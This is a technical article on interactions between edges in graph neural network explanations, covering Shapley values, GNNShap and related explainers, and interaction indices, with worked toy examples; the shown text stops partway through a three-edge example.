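# Interactions between edges in model explanations: Shapley methods, subgraph search and step-by-step construction

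## What does it mean for edges to act together in a prediction?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes as input a graph, which consists of nodes, the edges that join them, and usually numbers describing each node. In chemistry, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, and a GNN might predict whether a molecule causes mutations. Other GNNs classify social networks, proteins, or sprays of particles from a collider. A common way to explain a prediction is to name the few edges that mattered most to it. This works well enough when each edge contributes separately, but two bonds may determine the prediction together even though neither has an effect alone, or either bond may be enough, so that the other adds nothing.

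### From messages to an explanatory subgraph

A GNN processes its graph in layers, and *GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) breaks each layer into three steps. First, the network computes a message along each edge from the current representations (lists of numbers) of the two nodes the edge connects. It then aggregates the messages that arrive at each node, for example by summing them. Finally, it passes the aggregate and the node's old representation through a nonlinear function to get the node's new representation.

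After one layer, a node's representation depends on its direct neighbours, and after two layers it also depends on their neighbours. The nodes whose features can reach a given node make up its receptive field. For a prediction about a single node, the network computes the prediction from that node's last representation. For a prediction about a whole graph, such as a molecule, the network first pools the last representations of all the nodes into one.

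The explanations discussed here each cover one prediction by a trained network. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the method scores every edge and the high-scoring edges form an explanatory subgraph, a small part of the input that should account for the output. For images, an explanation is typically a heat map over pixels. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that graphs need a structural explanation instead, one that shows which nodes and edges mattered as well as which features.

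### Removing edges and recording the output

An explainer can run the network without an edge to find out what that edge contributes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods are based on this idea. The methods differ in how they remove features, which output they use, and whether they summarize the results as a score for each feature or as a selected set of features.

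The most direct way to remove an edge from a graph is to delete it, so that no message crosses it. GNNExplainer, one of the earliest methods designed for GNNs, instead gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and uses the final weights as scores, according to He and Mishne. In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) leave the edges in place and mask nodes, replacing each masked node's features with the average over the graph. One reason they give is that GNNs fit the particular shapes of their training graphs, such as molecules, and perform poorly on isolated fragments. A graph with most of its edges deleted is out of distribution, so the network's output on it may be a poor guide to how the network handles whole molecules.

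The same notation works for any removal rule. A coalition S is a set of edges that stay in the input while the explainer masks or removes the rest. The value function v(S) is the network's output for the explained class when only the edges in S remain. For example, *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (Patel and Ganguly, 2026) defines v(S) as the probability of the predicted class with every edge outside S set to zero. The value with no edges, v(∅), is the prediction without any information from neighbours. It need not be zero, since the atoms of a molecule may raise or lower the output even when the network uses no bonds.

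The output can be a probability p or its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Covert and colleagues list both options. Muschalik and colleagues use logits, the unbounded scores that a classifier computes before converting them to probabilities, because contributions add up more naturally on that scale. The choice of scale can change the sign of an interaction, as the nitro group example below shows.

### The interaction of two edges

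Suppose an explainer runs the network four times: with neither of two edges i and j, with i alone, with j alone, and with both. The interaction of the two edges is

I(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

The interaction between edges i and j is their joint effect, v({i, j}) − v(∅), minus their separate effects, v({i}) − v(∅) and v({j}) − v(∅). Equivalently, it is what i adds when j is present, v({i, j}) − v({j}), minus what i adds when j is absent, v({i}) − v(∅). Swapping i and j gives the same value.

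An interaction of zero means that the effects of the two edges add up. Muschalik and colleagues follow the usual convention that a positive value indicates synergy, where each edge contributes more when the other is present, and a negative value indicates redundancy, where the edges substitute for each other.

Message passing is enough to produce synergy, even in a simple chain where information from a node u can reach the target node t only through a node w. Akkas observes that a second-hop edge contributes nothing when the target has no first-hop edge. The far edge, u–w, therefore has the same value alone as no edges at all, and those two terms cancel in the formula. This leaves the amount that the far edge adds once the near edge, w–t, is in place. If u carries evidence for the predicted class, the pair shows synergy.

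If u carries evidence against the class, though, the same calculation gives a negative interaction, and calling that redundancy would be wrong because the two edges do not substitute for each other. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) notes that, in models that combine several kinds of input, a score at or below zero does not distinguish redundancy from antagonism. It therefore adds a check for redundancy, which requires that either feature alone nearly suffice and that having both neither greatly exceed nor contradict the stronger of the two. The same check can be made on a pair of edges, but it requires all four values, not just the interaction score.

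The interaction also depends on which other edges are in the input. An explainer can keep some set T of other edges in place during all four runs and compute v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T). *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three binary inputs, where a function returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If random values replace missing inputs, the average output is 1/2 unless all three real inputs are present. Any two inputs therefore have an interaction of 0 while the third is missing. When the third is present and the correct answer is 1, their interaction is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2. The paper concludes that a single signed number per pair cannot represent this kind of cooperation among all three inputs.

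### Two small examples

Two invented graphs make the definitions concrete. Example 1 has four edges, a, b, c and d. Edges a and b add 0.6 to the output when both are present and nothing when only one is. Edges c and d add 0.3 when either is present, and still 0.3 when both are. With no edges the output is 0, and with all four it is 0.9. These are the values of v for all sixteen coalitions:

| Example 1 | neither c nor d | c only | d only | c and d |
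|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither a nor b | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| a only | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b only | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| a and b | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The interaction of a and b is 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.6, which is synergy. The interaction of c and d is 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0 = −0.3, which is redundancy. A mixed pair such as a and c has an interaction of 0.3 − 0 − 0.3 + 0 = 0. These values stay the same when other edges are present. For example, with c present in all four terms, the interaction of a and b is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

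Example 2 has three edges, p, q and r. Either p or q alone adds 0.5, and both together also add 0.5. Edge r adds 0.2 regardless of the other two. All three together give 0.7.

| Example 2 | neither p nor q | p only | q only | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without r | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| with r | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Here p and q have an interaction of 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5, and r has no interaction with either.

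### What happens when one tests edges singly

The methods that take the least compute score each edge separately. An explainer can add each edge to an empty graph and record the gain, v({i}) − v(∅), or delete each edge from the full graph and record the drop. Covert and colleagues call these "include individual" and "remove individual". Each needs only one query (one run of the network on one masked input) per edge, plus a run on the empty or the full graph for comparison. Deletion is more familiar in work on GNNs. He and Mishne list it as a simple baseline called occlusion, and *From QSAR to deep learning*, which presents a set of tools for predicting mutagenicity, scores each atom of a molecule by how much the predicted probability changes when that atom is removed.

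| Edge | Gain when added to an empty graph | Drop when deleted from the full graph |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.6 |
| b | 0 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.3 | 0 |
| d | 0.3 | 0 |
| p | 0.5 | 0 |
| q | 0.5 | 0 |
| r | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In Example 1, adding edges one at a time and deleting them one at a time give opposite rankings. Adding puts c and d on top and makes a and b look worthless, although a and b together supply two thirds of the output. Deleting puts a and b on top and makes c and d look worthless, although removing both c and d lowers the output by 0.3. In Example 2, someone who used deletion to choose a single edge as the explanation would pick r, which yields 0.2 by itself, when either p or q alone would yield 0.5.

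Both tests are correct, but the drop measures edge i with all the other edges present, while the gain measures it with none. If R is the set of all edges other than i, the drop minus the gain is v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R) − v({i}) + v(∅), which is the interaction formula with R in place of the second edge. This difference is 0.6 for a, −0.3 for c and 0 for r. Running both tests can therefore show that an edge interacts with something in the rest of the graph, but not which edges it interacts with. The difference may also be 0 for an edge that has synergy with one neighbour and redundancy with another, because the two effects can cancel.

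Deleting edges in pairs gives more information, but the sign of the interaction is easy to get wrong. Deleting c and d together lowers the output by 0.3, while the sum of their single drops is 0. Deleting a and b together lowers it by 0.6, half the sum of their single drops. A joint drop larger than the sum of the single drops indicates redundancy, although "more than the sum of its parts" might suggest the opposite. In general, the joint drop minus the two single drops equals the negative of the pair's interaction with all other edges in place.

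### A nitro group, with two of the four values

A nitro group is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms. Chemists treat nitro groups on aromatic rings as a warning sign for mutagenicity, but some compounds that contain them are not mutagenic. *Bacterial mutagenicity test data*, a collection by a task force of the Japan Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, notes that plain nitrobenzene is not mutagenic, and neither were 5 of the 9 nitrobenzenes in its data. An explanation of a GNN describes how the network uses the group, which may not match the chemistry.

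Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, trained a two-layer GNN on Mutagenicity, a standard dataset of 4,337 molecules averaging about 31 bonds each. The network classified about 81% of molecules correctly. The researchers then gave the network pieces of the graph of one molecule it had labelled mutagenic. A single nitrogen–oxygen (N=O) bond gave a mutagenicity probability of 0.72, and two such bonds gave 0.95. A nitrogen–carbon bond alone gave 0.31, and adding a carbon–carbon bond raised that only to 0.35. They consider the N=O bonds a typical coalition, with more influence together than individually.

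The figures do establish that the second N=O bond adds 0.23 once the first is there. Whether the two bonds interact depends on what the second would have added alone, because the formula becomes

I = 0.95 − 0.72 − v(second) + v(∅) = 0.23 − [v(second) − v(∅)].

The interaction would be +0.13 if the second bond alone raised the output by 0.10, but −0.17 if it raised the output by 0.40. Wang and colleagues report neither v(second) nor v(∅). They also omit these values for the carbon bonds, so the small rise from 0.31 to 0.35 does not show redundancy either.

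We can reasonably guess one of the missing values. A GNN ignores the order in which the nodes are listed, so an isolated N=O bond is the same input whichever oxygen it came from. If the data record both bonds in the same way, the network should return 0.72 for the second bond too. The interaction is then v(∅) − 0.49, so it depends only on v(∅), the output for an input with neither bond. The table shows the interaction for three possible values of v(∅).

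| Assumed output with neither bond | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.29 | −0.33 |
| 0.31 | −0.18 | +0.26 |
| 0.50 | +0.01 | +1.06 |

In the middle row, the interaction has opposite signs on the two scales, as it does for any starting value between about 0.26 and 0.49. This happens because a probability cannot exceed 1. An output of 0.72 can rise by at most 0.28, so a second bond with the same strength of evidence as the first will add less probability than the first did. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of social networks, uses the term "mechanical" for an interaction that comes only from the curved relationship between log-odds and probability. The middle starting value is plausible, because the nitrogen–carbon bond alone produced 0.31. If the output with no bonds is close to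 the middle value, the standard example of a coalition is redundant in probability and synergistic in log-odds.

Two more runs, one with the second bond alone and one with neither, would be enough to measure the interaction in these isolated pieces, as long as the experimenter states the scale and whether the unbonded atoms stay in the input. It would also be worth running the network on the whole molecule, the molecule without each N=O bond in turn, and the molecule without both. These four inputs are much closer to the network's training data, and the interaction could well be different for them.

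Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, go further than Wang and colleagues and state that a nitro group contributes more than the sum of its two bonds. They give none of the four outputs to support this claim. Their method, SeeExplainer, also measures a contribution by the drop in output after removal. On that measure, a group that contributes more than the sum of its bonds would point to redundancy, as with c and d in Example 1. They are right to criticize explainers that perturb one edge at a time, but the nitro group does not yet illustrate the problem.

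Checking one pair takes four runs of the model. A complete table of v for a molecule with 31 bonds would take about 2.1 billion, so practical methods evaluate only some coalitions. These methods fall into three main families. Shapley-style attribution scores each edge by its marginal contribution, averaged over all orders of adding the edges, and its extensions also score pairs and larger groups. Subgraph search compares candidate subgraphs and returns the one with the best score. An early example is SubgraphX, from *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021). Step-by-step construction, the approach of Wang and colleagues' RC-Explainer, starts with no edges and adds one at a time, judging each by what it adds to the edges already chosen.

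## Does a Shapley value show that two edges cooperate?

A Shapley value cannot show that two edges cooperate. It combines an edge's separate effect and its interactions with other edges in one number, and very different models can produce the same numbers. Several GNN explainers nevertheless rank edges by Shapley value.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the value in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the players are edges or other features, and the winnings are the model's output. The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is the change in output when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value averages this change over all the orders in which the n features could be added:

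φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The factorials count orders: the members of S can precede i in |S|! ways, and the other features can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, out of n! orders in all.

Duval and Malliaros (2021), in *GraphSVX*, name four axioms that together allow only this rule:

- Efficiency: the values of all the features add up to the output with everything present, minus v(∅).
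- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets 0.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every coalition get the same value.
- Additivity: if the output is the sum of two parts, a feature's value is the sum of its values for the two parts.

### Two models with the same scores

In Example 1, edge a adds 0.6 if b is already present and nothing otherwise. Edge b comes before a in half of all orders, so a has a Shapley value of 0.3, and so does b. Edge c adds 0.3 unless d is already present, so c and d have Shapley values of 0.15 each. The four values add up to 0.9, the full output.

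The formula gives the same result. The coalitions that contain b but not a are {b}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {b, c, d}. Their weights are 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which sum to 1/2, and half of 0.6 is 0.3.

Now take a second model with no interactions at all. Edges a and b each add 0.3 to its output whatever else is present, and c and d each add 0.15. Its Shapley values are also 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15, but it responds quite differently when edges are missing:

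| Edges kept | Output in Example 1 | Output of the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.3 |
| a and b | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| c and d | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b, c and d | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| all four | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Someone who has only the four scores cannot tell which model produced them, because four numbers summarize the outputs for fifteen non-empty coalitions.

The axioms determine how each interaction is divided among the features. The output in Example 1 is a sum of four parts: 0.6 if a and b are both present, 0.3 if c is present, 0.3 if d is present, and −0.3 if c and d are both present. By additivity, we can score each part separately. In the part worth 0.6, c and d are dummies and a and b are symmetric, so a and b get 0.3 each. In the part worth −0.3, c and d get −0.15 each, which lowers their scores from 0.3 to 0.15. In general, if k features produce an effect only when all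 of them are present, each gets 1/k of it.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme case in which a model multiplies d independent inputs that each average zero. The expected output is 0 unless all d inputs are known, so every input gets 1/d of the prediction, even if one is much larger than the rest.

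A Shapley value of 0 does not rule out an interaction either. Suppose an edge adds 0.4 to the output by itself but subtracts 0.4 when a second edge is present. If these are the only two edges, the first edge's Shapley value is the average of those two effects, which is 0.

### Choosing edges from the ranking

An explainer usually turns the scores into a subgraph by keeping the highest-ranked edges. Example 2 shows how this can select redundant edges. Either p or q adds 0.5, but adding the other then contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25, while r has 0.2. The top two edges are p and q, but keeping only those gives an output of 0.5, while keeping p and r would give the full output of 0.7.

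Adding a third edge that duplicates p and q changes the ranking again. Each of the three then gets a Shapley value of about 0.17, and r moves to the top with 0.2. Selecting the top two edges would now be right, because they would be r and one of the duplicates. But selecting only the top edge would pick r, which gives 0.2, when any of the duplicates would give 0.5.

Statisticians have found the same problem when they use Shapley values to choose variables for a model. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use toy counterexamples to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against the goals of selection. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example with a chain of three variables. Each variable after the first equals the one before it plus noise, and the last determines the outcome, apart from some added noise. Once the last variable is known, the other two add nothing.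 But averaging each variable's contribution over all six orders gives values of 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, so both unnecessary variables score above zero.

### How GNNShap scores edges

Akkas built GNNShap to explain predictions about single nodes, with edges as the players. It first discards edges that cannot affect the prediction, which would score 0 anyway by the dummy axiom. Earlier explainers counted every edge among the nodes within reach of the target. But in a two-layer model, a message between two nodes that are both two hops from the target arrives too late to affect it. Leaving out such edges reduces the average number of players from 124 to 46 on Cora, a citation network, and from 7,374 to 948 on a network of Facebook pages.

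GNNShap then samples coalitions, dividing the samples among coalition sizes in proportion to each size's total weight, which is (n − 1)/(s(n − s)) for size s. With n = 30 edges and 25,000 samples, this assigns about 3,260 samples to single-edge coalitions and about 420 to coalitions of 15 edges. Only 30 single-edge coalitions exist, so GNNShap reassigns the surplus to other sizes. It still favors very small and very large coalitions, because they make it easier to see what one edge does, but it samples every size.

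Medium-sized coalitions can be essential. Suppose that 20 of 30 edges carry the same signal and the output switches from 0 to 1 once any ten of those 20 are present. An explainer that tried only coalitions of up to three edges, and their complements, would record 0 for every small coalition and 1 for every large one, so it could not tell which 20 edges matter.

Next, GNNShap runs the network on the sampled coalitions. It combines many masked graphs into one large graph of unconnected blocks, which a GPU can process in a single batch. Batching made this step 12 to 104 times faster. Between 23% and 29% of the samples needed no run because they contained no edge into the target node, so their output was v(∅).

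The last step is a regression, a technique that GNNShap takes from the general-purpose explainer Kernel SHAP. It fits a linear model in which the output for S is φ₀ plus the scores of the edges in S. Let M be a table of zeros and ones that records which edges each sample contains, W the sample weights, and y the recorded outputs. The scores are then

φ = (MᵀWM)⁻¹MᵀWy.

The fit would give the exact Shapley values if it included every coalition at its proper weight and were forced to be exact for the empty and the full graph. With only a sample of coalitions, it gives an estimate, and Akkas acknowledges that GNNShap does not guarantee the estimate's accuracy. *Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers* (2022) notes that estimates may need more samples to converge when the features depend on one another.

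A linear model has no term for interactions, so part of their effect ends up in its errors. In Example 1, the fitted model would predict 0.3 for edge a alone, where the true output is 0. A linear model would fit the additive model in the table above perfectly. A user could therefore take large errors as a sign that some edges interact, but GNNShap returns only the scores.

### Tests of GNNShap

Akkas compared GNNShap with other explainers on three citation networks, two co-author networks and one network of Facebook pages. A two-layer GNN classified the nodes, and each explainer scored the edges behind 100 predictions. The removal test deleted the ten highest-ranked edges and measured the change in the predicted probability, where a larger change is better. The keep test gave the GNN only the explanatory subgraph, here the top 70% of edges, and a smaller change is better.

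The table gives the results for Cora and PubMed, another citation network. Saliency uses gradients, and PGM-Explainer fits a probabilistic model to the network's responses. SVXSampler is GraphSVX's sampling strategy implemented in GNNShap's code. SVXSampler and GNNShap each used 10,000 samples per node here.

| Method | Removal test, Cora | Removal test, PubMed | Keep test, Cora | Keep test, PubMed | Seconds, Cora | Seconds, PubMed |
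|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.049 | 96 | 96 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.133 | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 734 | 4,793 |
| GraphSVX | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.074 | 0.047 | 908 | 1,282 |
| SVXSampler | 0.200 | 0.131 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 24 | 26 |
| GNNShap | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 7 | 5 |

GNNShap had the best keep-test score on all six networks. On the removal test, GraphSVX beat it only on PubMed, by a small margin. The comparison with GraphSVX is somewhat unfair because GraphSVX got 1,000 samples and scores nodes, so Akkas averaged the node scores to get edge scores. SVXSampler is a better control. It nearly matches GNNShap on the removal test but does far worse on the keep test, which suggests that sampling middle-sized sets of edges mainly helps identify the edges that do not matter.

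These tests provide little evidence about how well GNNShap handles redundancy. In Example 2, the removal test even gives the wrong pair a higher score. Deleting p and q lowers the output by 0.5, while deleting p and r lowers it by only 0.2 because q is still there. The keep test would favour p and r, but a subgraph with 70% of the edges is large enough to include many duplicates without leaving out edges like r.

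Researchers outside computer science have since used GNNShap, including Patel and Ganguly, who applied it to particle jets. Its main practical limit is memory. *Scalable GNN Explanations with Distributed Shapley Values* (Akkas, Devarakonda and Azad, 2026) introduces DistShap, a version that spreads the calculation over up to 128 GPUs. DistShap also pairs each sampled coalition with its complement, which helps the estimates converge.

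On one co-author network, DistShap matched GNNShap's removal-test scores. It explained 50 nodes in 16 seconds on eight GPUs, while GNNShap took 105 seconds on one. On three larger networks, where each prediction depended on 50,000 to 100,000 edges, GNNShap ran out of memory and DistShap took 106 to 171 seconds. DistShap drew 600,000 coalitions per node on these networks, only 6 to 12 per edge, but Akkas and colleagues saw little improvement on the removal test when it drew more.

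### What EdgeSHAPer and GraphSVX sample

*EdgeSHAPer* (Mastropietro, Pasculli and colleagues, 2022) treats the bonds of a molecule as the players. Unlike GNNShap, it estimates each bond's value separately, by averaging sampled marginal contributions. Each contribution takes two queries, one with the bond and one without, so 100 samples for each of 31 edges would take 6,200 queries.

The samples use random graphs in which each edge exists with a fixed probability. Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2022), in *Protocol to explain graph neural network predictions*, set this probability by default to the density of the molecule's graph, which is the fraction of possible edges that are present. A molecule with 30 atoms and 31 bonds has a density of about 7%. They found 100 samples per edge sufficient and report that each molecule takes 1 to 1.5 minutes on a laptop, with scores that vary slightly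 between runs. Users can choose probability or log-odds as the output, and the choice can matter, as in the nitro group example.

EdgeSHAPer can assign negative scores to bonds that count against the predicted class. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* cites this as the key difference between EdgeSHAPer and GNNExplainer. EdgeSHAPer did poorly on *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a benchmark built from chemical data. Its edge explanations averaged 0.34 to 0.39 across three types of GNN, while FlowX, which scores the flow of messages through the network, averaged 0.59 to 0.63 on the same three.

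GraphSVX explains a prediction about a node in terms of the other nodes and that node's own features. It switches off a node by cutting all the node's edges, and a feature by replacing it with its average value. It samples the smallest and largest coalitions first and moves toward the middle as its sampling budget allows. Duval and Malliaros tested it on synthetic graphs with planted patterns and on a set of molecules, and it identified the known patterns more accurately than its competitors on all but one task. Their proof that GraphSVX computes Shapley values assumes that the model is linear and the features are independent.

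When a coalition contains a distant node but no path from it to the target, GraphSVX restores a shortest path and gives the nodes along it average features. In the chain u–w–t, node u can then influence the target t even when w is switched off. For the same network, this removes some or all of the synergy that simply deleting edges would produce.

GraphSVX also samples features and nodes separately to save time. It varies the features with all other nodes switched off, and the nodes with all features switched on. Suppose a feature and a neighbouring node add 0.6 when both are present and nothing otherwise. The feature is only tested without the node, so it gets 0 and the node gets 0.6. The ordinary Shapley value would give each 0.3.

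### Objections, and a defence

Kumar and colleagues point out that the scores also depend on what counts as a separate player. Suppose features A and B add 0.6, but only together, so each scores 0.3. By their formulas, adding a feature C that is always identical to B raises A's score to 0.4 and gives B and C 0.1 each, even though the new model makes the same predictions for all realistic inputs. The same choice arises with molecules, where an explainer can treat a nitro group's bonds as separate players or as one.

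Kumar and colleagues also question additivity, which the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein called "mathematically convenient". Without it, a rule that gives equal shares to all features except dummies would satisfy the other axioms. In Example 1, each edge would get 0.225. That rule is useless for a linear model with unequal effects, and they argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for non-additive models if the aim is to find which changes to the input would move the output most. This seems too harsh for Example 1, where the values correctly assign a and b a total of 0.6. But they don't show that deleting a lowers the output by 0.6 while deleting c doesn't change it.

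*Feature Importance* (2023) questions whether importance should be additive when features interact, and asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean.

Research on logical explanations raises a more radical objection. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some irreducible explanation, a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and would no longer do so if any value were removed. For some functions, a relevant feature has an exact Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant feature has a non-zero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions of any number of variables. These proofs show that such functions exist, but not how often a trained GNN behaves like one.

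*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes part of the problem to the coalitions. It argues that every coalition is acceptable in a game, but some sets of features should not count in an explanation. This applies fairly strongly to GNNs, because many sampled coalitions are out of distribution. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about tabular data. If a model's third input was always the product of the first two during training, an explainer that varies the inputs separately will give the model combinations that never occurred in training, and the model's outputs on them will affect the scores.

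A defender of Shapley values can reply that they are meant to divide credit fairly, so a poor selection of edges is no evidence against them. Edges p and q make the same contribution, so it is fair to credit them equally. Covert and colleagues formally distinguish selection methods, which return a best coalition, from attribution methods, which return an allocation, so the Shapley axioms do not apply directly to selection. For example, the counterpart of symmetry requires only that exchanging p for q leave an equally good choice. In Example 2, {p, r} and {q, r} are both best, so a selection method can return either one. Covert and colleagues find no counterpart to efficiency or additivity, and the remaining properties do not single out one method.

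This is a good answer to Example 2 as a criticism of the Shapley value itself. But Example 2 still counts against explainers that compute fair shares and then use them to select edges, as GNNShap does when it builds its explanatory subgraph from the highest-ranked edges.

The selection step can be improved by discarding redundant edges. *Unsupervised Features Ranking via Coalitional Game Theory for Categorical Data* (2022) picks the feature with the highest Shapley value, discards any that are too strongly correlated with those already picked, and repeats. A similar rule for edges would choose p, discard q and then choose r. But it would have to measure redundancy in the model's output, because correlations in a dataset don't show whether two edges are substitutes in the network.

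Kumar and colleagues discuss another proposal, which averages over only some of the orders. If p always comes before q, then p gets 0.5, r gets 0.2 and q gets 0, so the top two edges are the right ones. But the user needs a reason to put p first, and Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation.

The players can also be whole fragments of a molecule. *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values* scores fragments after finding that atom-level scores could differ widely within one functional group. If a and b in Example 1 form one player, that player gets 0.6. The additive model would also give the pair 0.6, so the combined score does not show whether the two edges interact. To distinguish the two cases, an explainer has to score the interaction itself. Muschalik and colleagues compute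 such scores exactly for some GNNs.

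## How can the joint effect of a group be given its own number?

The output in Example 1 has four parts: one for a and b together, one each for c and d, and one for c and d together. Any value function splits up in this way, with one part for each group of edges, although many of the parts may be zero. The part that belongs to a group S is its Möbius interaction:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

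where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. For a pair, this is the interaction I(i, j). For three edges, it is the output with all three, minus the outputs for the three pairs, plus the outputs for the three single edges, minus v(∅).

Möbius interactions are easier to calculate by hand from the bottom up, starting with m(∅) = v(∅). For each larger group S, m(S) is v(S) minus the Möbius interactions of all the smaller groups inside S. In Example 1, a and b have interactions of 0 each, and c and d have 0.3 each. The pair {a, b} has 0.6 − 0 − 0 = 0.6, and {c, d} has 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.3. The group {a, b, c} has an output of 0.9, of which {a, b} accounts for 0.6 and c for 0.3, so its interaction is 0. All the remaining groups also have 0.

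This procedure guarantees that the parts add up to the output for every coalition:

v(T) = Σ m(S), summed over every S inside T.

For example, {b, c, d} contains the parts 0.3, 0.3 and −0.3, which add up to its output of 0.3. Muschalik and colleagues note that the Möbius interactions are the only numbers that add up in this way for every group. These interactions also distinguish Example 1 from the additive model with the same Shapley values, because the additive model has no part for any pair.

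### Averaging over the rest of the graph

A Möbius interaction measures a group with every edge outside it absent. To measure the group with some other edges T in place, one can keep T in every term of the sum. The result is the discrete derivative:

Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L), summed over every L inside S.

The discrete derivative of a group of edges S, with a set T of other edges present, equals the Möbius interaction m(S) plus the Möbius interactions of all larger groups that consist of S and some edges from T. For one edge, it is the marginal contribution of adding that edge to T. For two edges, it is their interaction with T present.

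Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, turned these derivatives into a single score per group. Their Shapley interaction index (SII) averages the discrete derivative over all coalitions of the other n − |S| players:

SII(S) = Σ [|T|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] × Δ_S(T).

The weights correspond to merging the members of S into one player and shuffling it with the others. SII is the discrete derivative at the set of players that come before the merged player, averaged over all shuffles. In Example 1, the derivative for a and b is 0.6 whatever else is present, so their SII is 0.6. The SII of c and d is −0.3.

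For a single edge, SII equals the Shapley value. The Shapley values already add up to the full output, so SII does not satisfy efficiency once the pair scores are included. In Example 1, the Shapley values total 0.9, and the two pair scores bring the sum to 1.2.

### Three indices that add up

Three later indices restore efficiency. Each requires the user to choose an order k, the size of the largest group that gets a score.

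The first, k-SII, keeps the SII scores for groups of size k and corrects the smaller groups. At order 2, it subtracts half of an edge's pair scores from the edge's Shapley value:

score of i = φ(i) − ½ Σ SII({i, j}), summed over every other edge j.

In Example 1, a gets 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and c gets 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) extends this rule from pairs to groups of any size, using a sequence of constants called Bernoulli numbers for the corrections.

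*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) instead gives groups smaller than k their Möbius interactions and assigns everything else to groups of size k. At order 2, an edge's score is what it adds to an empty graph. A pair's score is the average, over all orderings of the individual edges, of its discrete derivative at the set of edges that come before both members. The index is efficient and keeps larger interactions out of the single-edge scores, but those scores don't measure what an edge does when other edges are present.

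*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) fits a regression like the one in GNNShap, but with a term for every group up to size k as well as for every edge. The scores are those that best reproduce v(S) across all coalitions. The fit must be exact for the empty and the full graph, which makes the scores efficient. But because the regression adjusts all the scores together, a score may no longer match any effect one could measure directly.

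On Example 1, all three indices give 0.6 to the pair a and b, −0.3 to the pair c and d, and the Möbius values to single edges. Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that if a model is a sum of terms that each involve at most k features, all three indices of order k return exactly those terms. Their proof assumes either that the explainer replaces missing features without regard to the ones it keeps, or that the features are independent.

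### Three edges that work only together

The indices disagree when the model contains an interaction among more edges than the chosen order. Example 3 has three edges, x, y and z, and its output is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. The only non-zero Möbius interaction is m({x, y, z}) = 1. An explanation of order 2 has no term for three edges, so it must spread this interaction over pairs and single edges.

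For x and y, the discrete derivative is 0 without z and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 with z. SII treats x and y as a single player, and z comes before that player in half of all orderings. Each pair therefore gets 1/2, and the three pairs alone sum to 1.5, although the output never exceeds 1.

The Shapley-Taylor index shuffles all three edges separately. Edge z comes before both x and y in one third of all orders, so each pair gets 1/3. No edge adds anything to an empty graph, so each single edge gets 0.

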